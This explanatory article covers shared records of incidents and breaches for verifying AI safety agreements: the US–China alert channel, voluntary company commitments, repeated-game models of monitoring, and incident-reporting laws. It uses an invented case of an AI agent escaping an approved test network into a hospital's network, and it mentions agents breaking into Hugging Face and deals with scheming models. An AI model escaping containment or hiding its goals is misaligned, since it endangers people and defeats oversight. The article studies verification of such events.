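# Shared records of incidents and breaches for verifying AI safety agreements

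## What a shared record is and which AI agreements would use one

A shared record of incidents and breaches is a set of entries and supporting evidence that all parties to an agreement hold in the same form and can check. It lets parties who distrust each other judge compliance from the same facts. Arms control and ceasefire monitoring have used such records for decades, but the idea is new in artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies made several AI agreements in 2026 that could use a shared record, though none is publicly known to have one.

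### The basic terms

A safety agreement is a set of commitments about developing or using AI. The parties may be two states, two companies, or a company and a government. Some commitments restrict what a party may do, such as how it may test a dangerous system. Others require it to give the other side information through declarations or notifications. A declaration is a party's statement of what it holds or does, due at fixed times. For example, a government might list its large data centres every January. A notification is due when a specified event happens.

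Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, from declarations, inspectors, computer logs or any other source. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is complying. For example, metering a data centre's power supply is monitoring, and comparing the readings with the limit in the agreement is verification. Verification may end in a finding, which is a formal conclusion that a party did or did not breach the agreement.

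An incident is an event involving an AI system that caused harm or could have. A breach is conduct that fails to meet a stated commitment. Either can occur without the other. Suppose countries A and B have agreed that developers will test the hacking skills of their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) only inside an isolated network that an outside inspector has approved. They have also agreed that each government will notify the other within 72 hours of learning that an agent has entered a network on the other's territory. During an approved test by a company in A, an agent finds a flaw that neither the company nor the inspector knew of, gets out, and logs in to a hospital's network in B. The company shuts the agent down, A notifies B the next day, and no patient is harmed. This is a serious incident because harm could easily have followed, but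 it isn't a breach because A and the company did everything they had promised.

Suppose the company skips the inspection, but the isolation happens to be sound and the agent stays inside. Nothing has happened that could have hurt anyone in B, but skipping the inspection is still a breach. Or suppose the inspection took place, the agent got out, and A's government knew for three weeks before telling B. Then the escape is an incident and the delay is the breach. A record of breaches alone would leave out the first case, an incident without a breach, from which both countries have something to learn. The skipped inspection may be the better sign of how the company will behave next time, but it would be missing from a record of incidents alone.

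In the same escape, the event to be recorded is the agent's login to the hospital network. The evidence is split between two countries. The hospital has login times and network addresses, and the company has the agent's transcript and the logs of the isolated network. A writes an entry in the agreed format, giving the time, the system, what happened and a list of the evidence, and both governments keep the same copy. B then checks the entry against the hospital's data and asks about anything that does not fit. The next step is attribution, in which the parties establish which system logged in, who was operating it and who is legally responsible, since the login might have come from a customer who had rented the same model. No one can compare the conduct with the text of the agreement and reach a finding until this is done. Until there is a finding, the entry can stay neutral about blame,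 which makes it easier for A to write.

### The US–China incident channel

The arrangement between the United States and China is the most prominent candidate for such a record, though the two countries have agreed on little so far. They first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in Woodside, California, in 2023, and agreed to hold further talks. Those talks opened in Switzerland in 2024 and went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and steered the talks to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command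 and control of nuclear weapons.

According to Sullivan, the incoming Trump administration had little interest in continuing. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos, which could break into computer systems on its own, alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials told the Los Angeles Times of quiet discussions about an emergency channel whose form was still undecided. A concrete proposal came in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, describes it as an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* lists cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure among the worries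 behind it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the teams discussed AI during their consultations on economic and trade issues. The Treasury has led on the American side since then.

The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. This difference hardly matters as long as the channel carries only phone calls, but the two governments would need to resolve it if they kept a shared record. Most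 researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, so a party that wanted to keep an embarrassing accident out of the record could argue that its system was not superintelligent.

Neither President Trump nor his science adviser wanted the arrangement to expand much. According to VietNamNet, Trump said that the United States would not share its AI advances with China and that he and Xi had spent little time on the subject. The adviser, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a post that Stan quotes that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

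Bessent went somewhat further in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The exchange is more relevant to a shared record. If each government knew how the other tests its models, it could begin to say what a properly run test looks like, and the invented case above depends on that definition. But the exchange would be a discussion among experts, and it would not bind anyone to follow the practices.

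Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed on military uses. His wording, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contains at least two different rules. One is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that an AI system makes. Another is that no major military operation should start without human involvement. An air-defence system that picks its own targets during a small skirmish might break the first rule but not the second.

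The presidents' understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no text to settle which rule they meant. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with this commitment on military AI. The two governments also have an incident channel, but they have not published a commitment that it could be used to check.

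It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since Shenzhen. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, counted the September talks as the first round, gave 27 November as the date of the next session, and named He and Bessent as the dialogue's leads. UDN appears to be the only outlet that gave a date, and as of early December neither government seems to have published an account of such a session or any rules for the channel. The two militaries, by contrast, have met on publicly known dates. Their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a group on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Navies have had rules for such encounters since the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, so these officers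 can draw on established practice. Even so, a new memorandum on preventing accidents was making slow progress.

### What the two governments have and have not published

The only public description of what would trigger an alert is Bessent's reference to "serious" incidents. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan notes. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither government has named the office that would send or receive alerts. Nor has either published a deadline for replies, a duty to supply evidence, or a procedure for disputed alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps on 17 November that VietNamNet had listed in September. Classified arrangements may exist, and a channel between security officials could work well without public rules, but outsiders could not then tell whether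 a party had used it properly.

Specialists who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen meeting suggested ways to fill the gaps. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Agents built on OpenAI models had already done something similar in July, when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The invented agent that entered a hospital network and harmed no patient would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The two call for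 different messages, because a government can report an accident in its own laboratory, even if doing so is embarrassing, but is very unlikely to report an attack it ordered.

Triolo also pointed out that each country would first need domestic rules obliging its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can only pass on what it knows. The two governments would then have to agree on the threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the work. Patchy domestic reporting would leave gaps in what they share, even if both act in good faith. Gilad Abiri proposed going beyond incidents in a 24 November opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He argued that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would provide a standard for identifying the breaches to record.

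An alert channel carries messages that each government chooses to send about its own side, so for now it is not a verification system. These alerts are not notifications as defined above, because a notification is sent in response to a specified event, and the governments have not published any specification of such events. When no alert arrives, the other government cannot tell whether there was no incident, the company hid one, or officials judged it not serious enough to report. When an alert does arrive, the receiving government has no agreed right to see the logs behind it and no body where it can contest the alert.

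The channel is still worth having. Its first purpose is to stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and a quick, roughly accurate call does that better than a complete file a month later. Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy argue for regular contact in their commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). Triolo expected that the channel could stay useful when tension is high, provided that the two sides protect the sensitive information sent over it. The channel could also be the start of a shared record. If both governments kept each alert as sent, with its time and any reply, they would hold a small set of identical entries and give up almost no secrecy. Adding the evidence behind each alert would be much harder, because the logs that prove what an agent did may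 also reveal what it can do.

### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing the United States has to a safety agreement between government and industry. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing. A shared record could still be useful, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise risks its reputation only if others find out. Some breaches would be easy to see,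 such as a failure to appoint an auditor, but outsiders would need the auditor's evidence to tell whether a company's internal controls worked on the day an agent escaped.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, people from independent organisations who examine a developer's work from inside the company. He also called for coordination within the industry on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported that month. In the terms used here, an embedded evaluator does monitoring. The evaluator may see a skipped inspection, which would never appear in a list of incidents because nothing went wrong. If the evaluator's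 notes go only to the company being examined, they are a private record. They become part of a shared one when a government or a rival company that has made the same promise can also read them, and when the evaluator can record unwelcome findings without losing access.

### Agreements with AI systems

Some researchers have proposed agreements in which one party is an AI system. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that the power to make contracts and hold property would give AI systems a reason to cooperate with people. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, in *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), consider offering payment to a model with goals of its own in exchange for useful work or for revealing those goals. Such deals fall outside the definition of a safety agreement given above, but the need for a trustworthy record is greatest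 in them. A model sees only its input, which the developer usually controls. The developer can show it a forged record of promises kept, or make the same offer a thousand times as an experiment with no intention of paying. A model that keeps no memory between sessions also cannot notice that a payment never came. Protecting the record better against alteration does not solve this, since the model would have to take the developer's word that the protection exists. An independent trustee could hold the payment and report on it, but the model would still need a way to know that the message came from the trustee. The model might do better to rely on what it learned in training about how the developer has treated earlier promises, if enough of that history is public and the developer has not edited it out of the training data.

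## Why both parties need the same evidence

Two parties that have promised restraint must repeatedly choose whether to keep the promise or break it secretly to gain an advantage. Economists study such situations as repeated games. In their models, even good evidence may fail to sustain an agreement if each side sees only its own part of the evidence. Much of this work concerns cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. A cartel cannot ask a court to enforce its agreement, and two rival governments are in much the same position.

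### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose countries A and B have agreed to limit how they develop AI. In each round, say once a year, each country either restrains itself or races ahead. The payoffs below come from Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), which use them for two partners who can work or shirk. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
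|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A races | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Racing gives A one point more than holding back, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If they played only once, both would race and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get if neither raced. Repetition can change this, because a country that races now may lead the other to race later. This threat works only if each country cares enough about later rounds and has a fair chance of finding out what the other did.

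Each country infers the other's choice from signals such as power readings or an inspector's report, which are sometimes wrong. Suppose the monitoring raises an alarm in 90% of the rounds in which one country races and in 5% of the rounds in which both restrain themselves. An alarm when both restrain themselves is a false alarm, because it signals a breach when both are complying.

Monitoring is public if both parties see the same signal and private if each sees only its own. An inspector's report that goes to both governments counts as public in this sense, even if nobody else may read it. Monitoring is private if, for example, each government relies on its own intelligence service.

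### One false alarm, shared and private

Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, adds a second round that stands for the rest of the relationship. In an AI agreement, this is where each country either continues the agreement or suspends it. Each gets 3 if both continue, 1 if both suspend, and 0 if only one suspends. A penalty that only one side expects is therefore worse for both than one that both expect.

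If the signal is shared, both countries see the alarm go off even though both have kept their word. A knows that it did nothing wrong, but it also knows that B has seen the alarm and will suspend, as they agreed in advance. A therefore suspends too, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0, and it recognises B's suspension as the agreed penalty. In a longer game, they could resume after a fixed period.

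Now suppose each country has its own monitoring, and only B's raises an alarm, so B suspends. A has complied and seen no alarm, so the suspension looks to A like an unprovoked breach. Both get 0. If the relationship continues, A is likely to retaliate, and B may take that as proof that its alarm was right. Each can then sincerely blame the other for starting it. Something similar could happen under the US–China incident channel, which has no published rule for responding to an alert.

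B may anticipate this and ignore its alarm. If the agreement is working, B expects A to have complied, so it attributes the alarm to error. It also expects A to continue, because there is a 95% chance that A's own monitoring shows nothing. Continuing is then worth 2.85 to B on average, and suspending 0.05. But A can work this out too. If an alarm never leads to a penalty, A gets 6 over the two rounds by racing in the first (3 + 3) and 5 by restraining itself (2 + 3), so it races. With a shared alarm that both sides act on, A would get 4.2 by racing and 4.9 by restraining itself.

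This reasoning holds for any error rate above zero. Wolitzky proves that if the two countries' errors are unrelated, both countries race in the first round in every strict equilibrium, meaning every pair of plans from which each country would lose by departing. More accurate private monitoring does not help unless it becomes perfect. Cooperation can survive if the private signals are accurate and closely correlated, since each country can then infer from its own signal what the other has probably seen. A shared record helps in the same way. A already knows whether it complied, but the record shows it what B has seen.

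### Penalties when nobody cheated

False alarms still harm parties that share the same evidence. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyzed this harm in a cartel whose members all see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm produced too much, or only that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed time, which hurts all of them, and then go back to restricting output.

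In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows it. Weak demand causes all the price wars, but the firms still go through with them because if they let one low price go unpunished, cheating would become profitable. In Green and Porter's example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and the penalty lasts ten weeks, so the cartel has about one price war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

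Under an AI agreement that worked this way, B might penalize A while believing that A had probably complied. Politicians would find this hard to explain at home. It would be easier if the agreement defined the penalty as a response to a recorded alarm, so that A could accept it without admitting a breach.

The simplest response to an alarm is to end the agreement for good. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each round, two countries that never cheat would then keep the agreement for 20 rounds on average. If each values the next round at 90% of the present one, their average payoff is about 1.38, compared with 2 if the agreement never ended. Wolitzky shows that the parties do better with a more tolerant rule, under which they usually carry on after an alarm and end the agreement with a probability just high enough to make racing unprofitable. Here that probability is about 7%, and the average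 payoff rises to 1.94. Governments are unlikely to decide this by lottery, but a short suspension after every alarm can give the same incentive.

The best average payoff under such a rule, in which both sides always act alike, is

2 − f / (d − f)

where *f* is the false-alarm rate and *d* is the detection rate. At *f* = 5% and *d* = 90% this gives 1.94. If detection falls to 50%, the payoff drops only to 1.89, but if false alarms rise to 20% it drops to 1.71. In this example, then, the parties would lose less by missing many breaches than by accusing each other too often. Greater patience does not recover the loss. Once the parties are patient enough for the rule to work at all, the payoff no longer depends on how much they value the future.

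The loss remains because the alarm does not show who raced, so the penalty has to fall on both. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that if the shared signals do distinguish one player's breach from another's, players who are patient enough can come as close as they like to the full payoff from cooperation. Wolitzky illustrates the idea with a separate signal for each player. A player whose signal is bad pays the other a fine, which comes to about 1.18 with the error rates above. False alarms strike both players equally often, so the fines cancel out over time. Racing gains a player 1 point but raises its chance of paying the fine from 5% to 90%, which cancels the gain, and a slightly larger fine makes racing a loss. A player that refuses to pay ends the cooperation. Countries could replace the fine with some other one-sided burden, such as an extra inspection, provided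 that it is worth something to the other side and that they know which of them caused the alarm.

The kind of evidence also matters when the parties review it often. In a 1991 model by Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce, which Wolitzky summarises, signals arrive at random moments. If the signals are bad news that racing makes more frequent, cooperation can survive even when the rounds are very short. If they are good news that restraint makes more frequent, cooperation breaks down when rounds are very short, at least under rules that treat both players alike. Most short rounds pass without news, so the lack of good news is almost no evidence of a breach, and punishing it would mostly hurt parties that had complied. Entries about incidents and breaches are bad news, while occasional certificates of good conduct are good news and would be a poor basis for quick penalties on their own.

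### Turning private evidence into shared evidence

Governments will keep collecting much of their evidence privately, which is the harder case in theory. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the difficulty to the players having no information in common. One remedy is for them to tell each other what they have seen. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, study firms that see only their own sales. A firm with low sales suspects that a rival has secretly cut its price, while a firm with normal sales suspects nothing. Matsushima and Kandori construct equilibria in which the firms voluntarily report their observations, and they prove that cooperation can then be sustained.

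But B may have a reason to keep quiet about an alarm if the penalty would hurt B as well. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, studies this problem and finds that players can deter cheating with smaller losses if they delay revealing their observations. With three or more players, the group may be able to detect a breach without a report from every member, so one member's silence matters less. Compte's result for two players is weaker, although they can almost always come close to the efficient outcome. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, extends the method to correlated private signals.

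This is an argument for two governments to bring a third party that can report into their agreement. The theorem does not directly cover a neutral inspectorate, because the third player in the model has its own stake in the game. Still, an inspectorate that the penalty does not hurt would have less reason than B to hide an alarm.

Shared evidence is not necessary for cooperation. Later theorems show that players can sustain cooperation with private signals and no communication, using strategies that make each player exactly indifferent between restraint and racing. An indifferent player is willing to respond to a bad signal with a penalty even when it learns nothing from the signal. Wolitzky calls the realism of these strategies debatable. A player with even a slight preference for one action on a given day would probably follow that preference and disregard the signal. A government has such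 preferences because it has a budget, an election and a military to consider.

### What experiments show about forgiveness

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how people handle errors when both sides see the same record. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated games with the same structure as the table above. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another with the same partner. In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight. Players learned their partner's actual move, but not whether the partner had intended it.

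When the gains from cooperation were large enough to make it an equilibrium, players cooperated 49% to 61% of the time, compared with 32% when the gains were too small. In the games with larger gains, players still cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many cooperative players waited for two or three defections before punishing, and the successful strategies were lenient in this way. In the game with the smallest gains, however, always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most. So the case for leniency depends on whether the agreement is worth keeping for both sides.

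A few errors did little damage to cooperation. In the game with the highest gains, Fudenberg and colleagues found a cooperation rate of 78% without errors and 82% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen. The rate fell to 59% when the computer reversed one move in eight.

In a follow-up study, *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013) also showed players what their partner had intended. Cooperation returned to the level of games without errors, and more than two thirds of the players used strategies that ignored the actual outcome. This happened even when the gains were too small for cooperation to be an equilibrium with intentions hidden. This is a reason for a shared record to include how an event came about, such as who approved a test and what safeguards were in place. But the players could trust what they were shown about their partner's intention, whereas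 a government reading another's account of an accident has to consider that the accident may have been staged or the account rewritten afterwards.

### How much an alarm proves

So far the parties have responded to alarms by rule. They will also want to know how likely a breach is after an alarm, which depends on how common they think breaches are. Suppose B believes, before seeing any evidence, that A breaks the agreement in 10% of rounds. In 1,000 rounds, B would expect 100 to contain a breach. The monitoring would catch 90 of these and raise 45 false alarms in the other 900 rounds. Since 90 of the 135 alarms are real, the probability of a breach after one alarm is 67%. If a second, independent source with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 97%.

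Now suppose A's government trusts its companies and puts the chance of a breach at 1%. Out of 1,000 rounds, it expects 9 real alarms and 49.5 false ones, so the same alarm raises its estimate to only 15%. A government can be unsure about its own side because its companies may not have told it everything.

| Belief before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
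| 10% | 67% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 98% |

The two governments have read the same record correctly and used the same error rates, yet after one alarm B thinks a breach is likely and A thinks it is not. The alarm has widened the gap between their beliefs from 9 percentage points to 51. A second alarm reduces it to about 21 points and a third to less than 2. Shared evidence removes arguments about what the monitoring showed, and enough of it brings the conclusions together, but a single alarm may leave the parties further apart. This is another reason to agree in advance on what response a given alarm requires, so that the parties can act without first settling whose prior belief was right.

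Two alarms are this strong as evidence only if the sources make their mistakes independently. Suppose that whenever the first source gives a false alarm, there is a 50% chance that the second does too, because both use the same faulty sensor data. Both then give false alarms in 2.5% of compliant rounds, compared with 0.25% for independent sources. If B started at 10%, two alarms now bring it to 78%, rather than the 97% that independent sources would give. If the second source only repeats the first, B stays at 67%. A second agency therefore adds little if it reads the same company log as the first, even if it writes its own report. In the earlier hospital network case, the hospital's login data and the company's transcript would make a better pair, because one fault is unlikely to corrupt both. The parties should hold identical copies of the record but fill it from sources that are as independent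 as possible.

### Where real agreements differ from the model

The repeated game assumes that later rounds matter. With the error rates above, ending the agreement after an alarm deters racing only if each side values the next round at least about 38% as much as the present one. A government that expects a lead in AI to decide the rivalry permanently may value the next round less than that, and better evidence would not change its choice. The rounds are also separate in the model, so both sides start afresh after a penalty. In practice, a country that trained a forbidden AI model during a breach could still have it when the suspension ends, so the penalty would have to be larger.

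The payoffs in the table are known and certain, but the benefit of restraint in AI is often an accident that never happened. This uncertainty may matter even when the evidence is perfect. In an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Roth, players learned to cooperate much less well when their payoffs were noisy, even though they could see exactly what their partner had done.

Nobody knows the detection and false-alarm rates for most ways of monitoring AI development, and a party that wants to cheat will look for the method with the lowest detection rate. If the false-alarm rate is 20% instead of 5%, one alarm raises a prior of 10% to 33% instead of 67%. The parties could narrow this uncertainty by testing their instruments together on cases where they already know whether a breach occurred. They would also have to agree on what counts as a breach, which is an assumption of the model. The United States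 and Russia argued for years over whether a Russian missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

Evidence also tends to arrive late. An investigation of an escaped agent may take months, by which time both sides have made further choices. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows that cooperation can survive random delays if the players use strategies that allow for late information. In one of the paper's models, some signals never arrive, though those that do are almost perfectly accurate. An AI agreement could allow for delays by setting a date for judging each period, late enough for most of the evidence to have arrived. The model also assumes that the parties lose nothing by sharing evidence, whereas a government may have to reveal secrets to prove that it complied.

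## Deciding what must be recorded

The repeated-game models assume that both sides know what counts as a breach, but in a real agreement, negotiators have to write this down. Nobody can mark a promise to "test dangerous AI systems safely" as kept or broken, because two honest readers could disagree about what it requires. The parties also have to decide which incidents are serious enough to record, since AI systems fail in small ways all the time.

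### Making a promise checkable

The parties can judge a commitment later if they settle six things in its text. The table shows them for the invented agreement between countries A and B on testing AI agents' hacking skills.

| Part | Wording that the parties can check |
|---|---|
| Duty | Test an agent's hacking skills only inside an isolated network that the inspector has approved |
| Who owes it | The company that runs the test; its government answers for the company to the other government |
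| Date | From 1 January 2028; the approval must be no more than 30 days old when a test starts |
| Measure | The number of tests that start without a valid approval; one is enough for a breach |
| Evidence | The inspector's signed approval, the network's settings, and the start and end times, due 14 days after each test |
| Exceptions | A test that reproduces an attack already under way, if the company tells the inspector within 24 hours |

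Suppose a company in A runs 40 tests in a year, and the inspector has approved the network for 39 of them. Under the vague promise, the company could claim it had tested safely, but the wording in the table makes the one unapproved test a breach. The parties can establish this without arguing about whether anyone was in danger.

The other parts prevent familiar excuses. If the text named only the company, A's government could reply that the breach was not its own. If the exception required no message to the inspector, the company could claim the exception afterwards for any test it had failed to get approved. Some loopholes remain. For example, a company might avoid the rule on tests by calling the same exercise "training", so the agreement would need to define a test by what the agent does.

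### Eight White House promises as 30 questions

The fullest attempt to check AI companies' promises in this way is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored 16 companies on an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration obtained from 15 of them in 2023 and from Apple in July 2024. The White House had not specified what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers first turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on an excerpt from the original wording.

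One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. This commitment became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff whose jobs require it. Other commitments needed more interpretation, such as the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for this if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

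Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, safety frameworks and rules for bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They searched by hand and with the AI search tool Perplexity, and reviewed the documents it found. Two researchers then independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was one of the main reasons for the disagreements.

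The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies passed the question about joining a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the one about sharing information with the government.

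A few points can noticeably change these averages. In one version of the paper, a chart shows Palantir with all three points on weight security, although the company received zero in the text. That version reports an average of 23% for weight security, which would be 17% without Palantir's three points. An error like this is easy to trace because the researchers released a justification for every score. A shared record would also need to link each score to its evidence.

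A zero in this study means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without publishing anything. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. The 17% therefore measures what companies disclosed about their security, and their actual security may be much better.

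A point is also limited as evidence because it rests on the company's own account. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also do not show whether the promise changed what a company did.

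A shared record should therefore have at least three marks for each commitment: kept, broken and not shown. If the commitment says what evidence is due and when, a company that misses the date has broken its duty to supply evidence, even if nobody knows whether it broke the main promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence is sufficient and fit each company's role. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights made little sense for them.

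### Keeping every version of a commitment

Commitments change, so the record has to preserve the text that was in force on each date. In July 2023, the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, such as GPT-4. In September, when eight more companies joined, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. If a smaller company then released a model that was better than its previous best but weaker than GPT-4, all eight commitments would apply to that model under the September text but none would under the July text.

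Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

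Suppose a company with the same two policies continued development without adequate safeguards on 10 February and again on 10 March, with a rival close behind both times. Only its conduct in February broke a promise. Someone who had only the new policy would find no breach, while someone who had only the old one would find two. The record should also include the policy change itself, with the dates it was announced and took effect and the company's reasons. A company that openly withdraws a promise has not broken it, but a rival that made a similar promise in return may want to reconsider.

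State law now gives outsiders some warning of such changes. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. California has the same deadline, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Outsiders may therefore be judging a company for up to a month by a text it no longer follows. New York's section on frameworks does not require the company to keep the old text online, and Wang and colleagues found that AI companies often remove documents from their websites, so the parties to an agreement should keep their own dated copies.

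### What the law already requires companies to report

Domestic rules determine which incidents a government hears about. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the law has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

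The European Union (EU) has comparable rules in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it. The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

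| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires injury, death or enormous damage | The same definition | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights |
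| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the type of incident |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | No separate deadline in the Code |
| Who receives the report | The state Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

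The states also count their deadlines from different events. In California, the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its inquiry unfinished. New York's urgent warning does not replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

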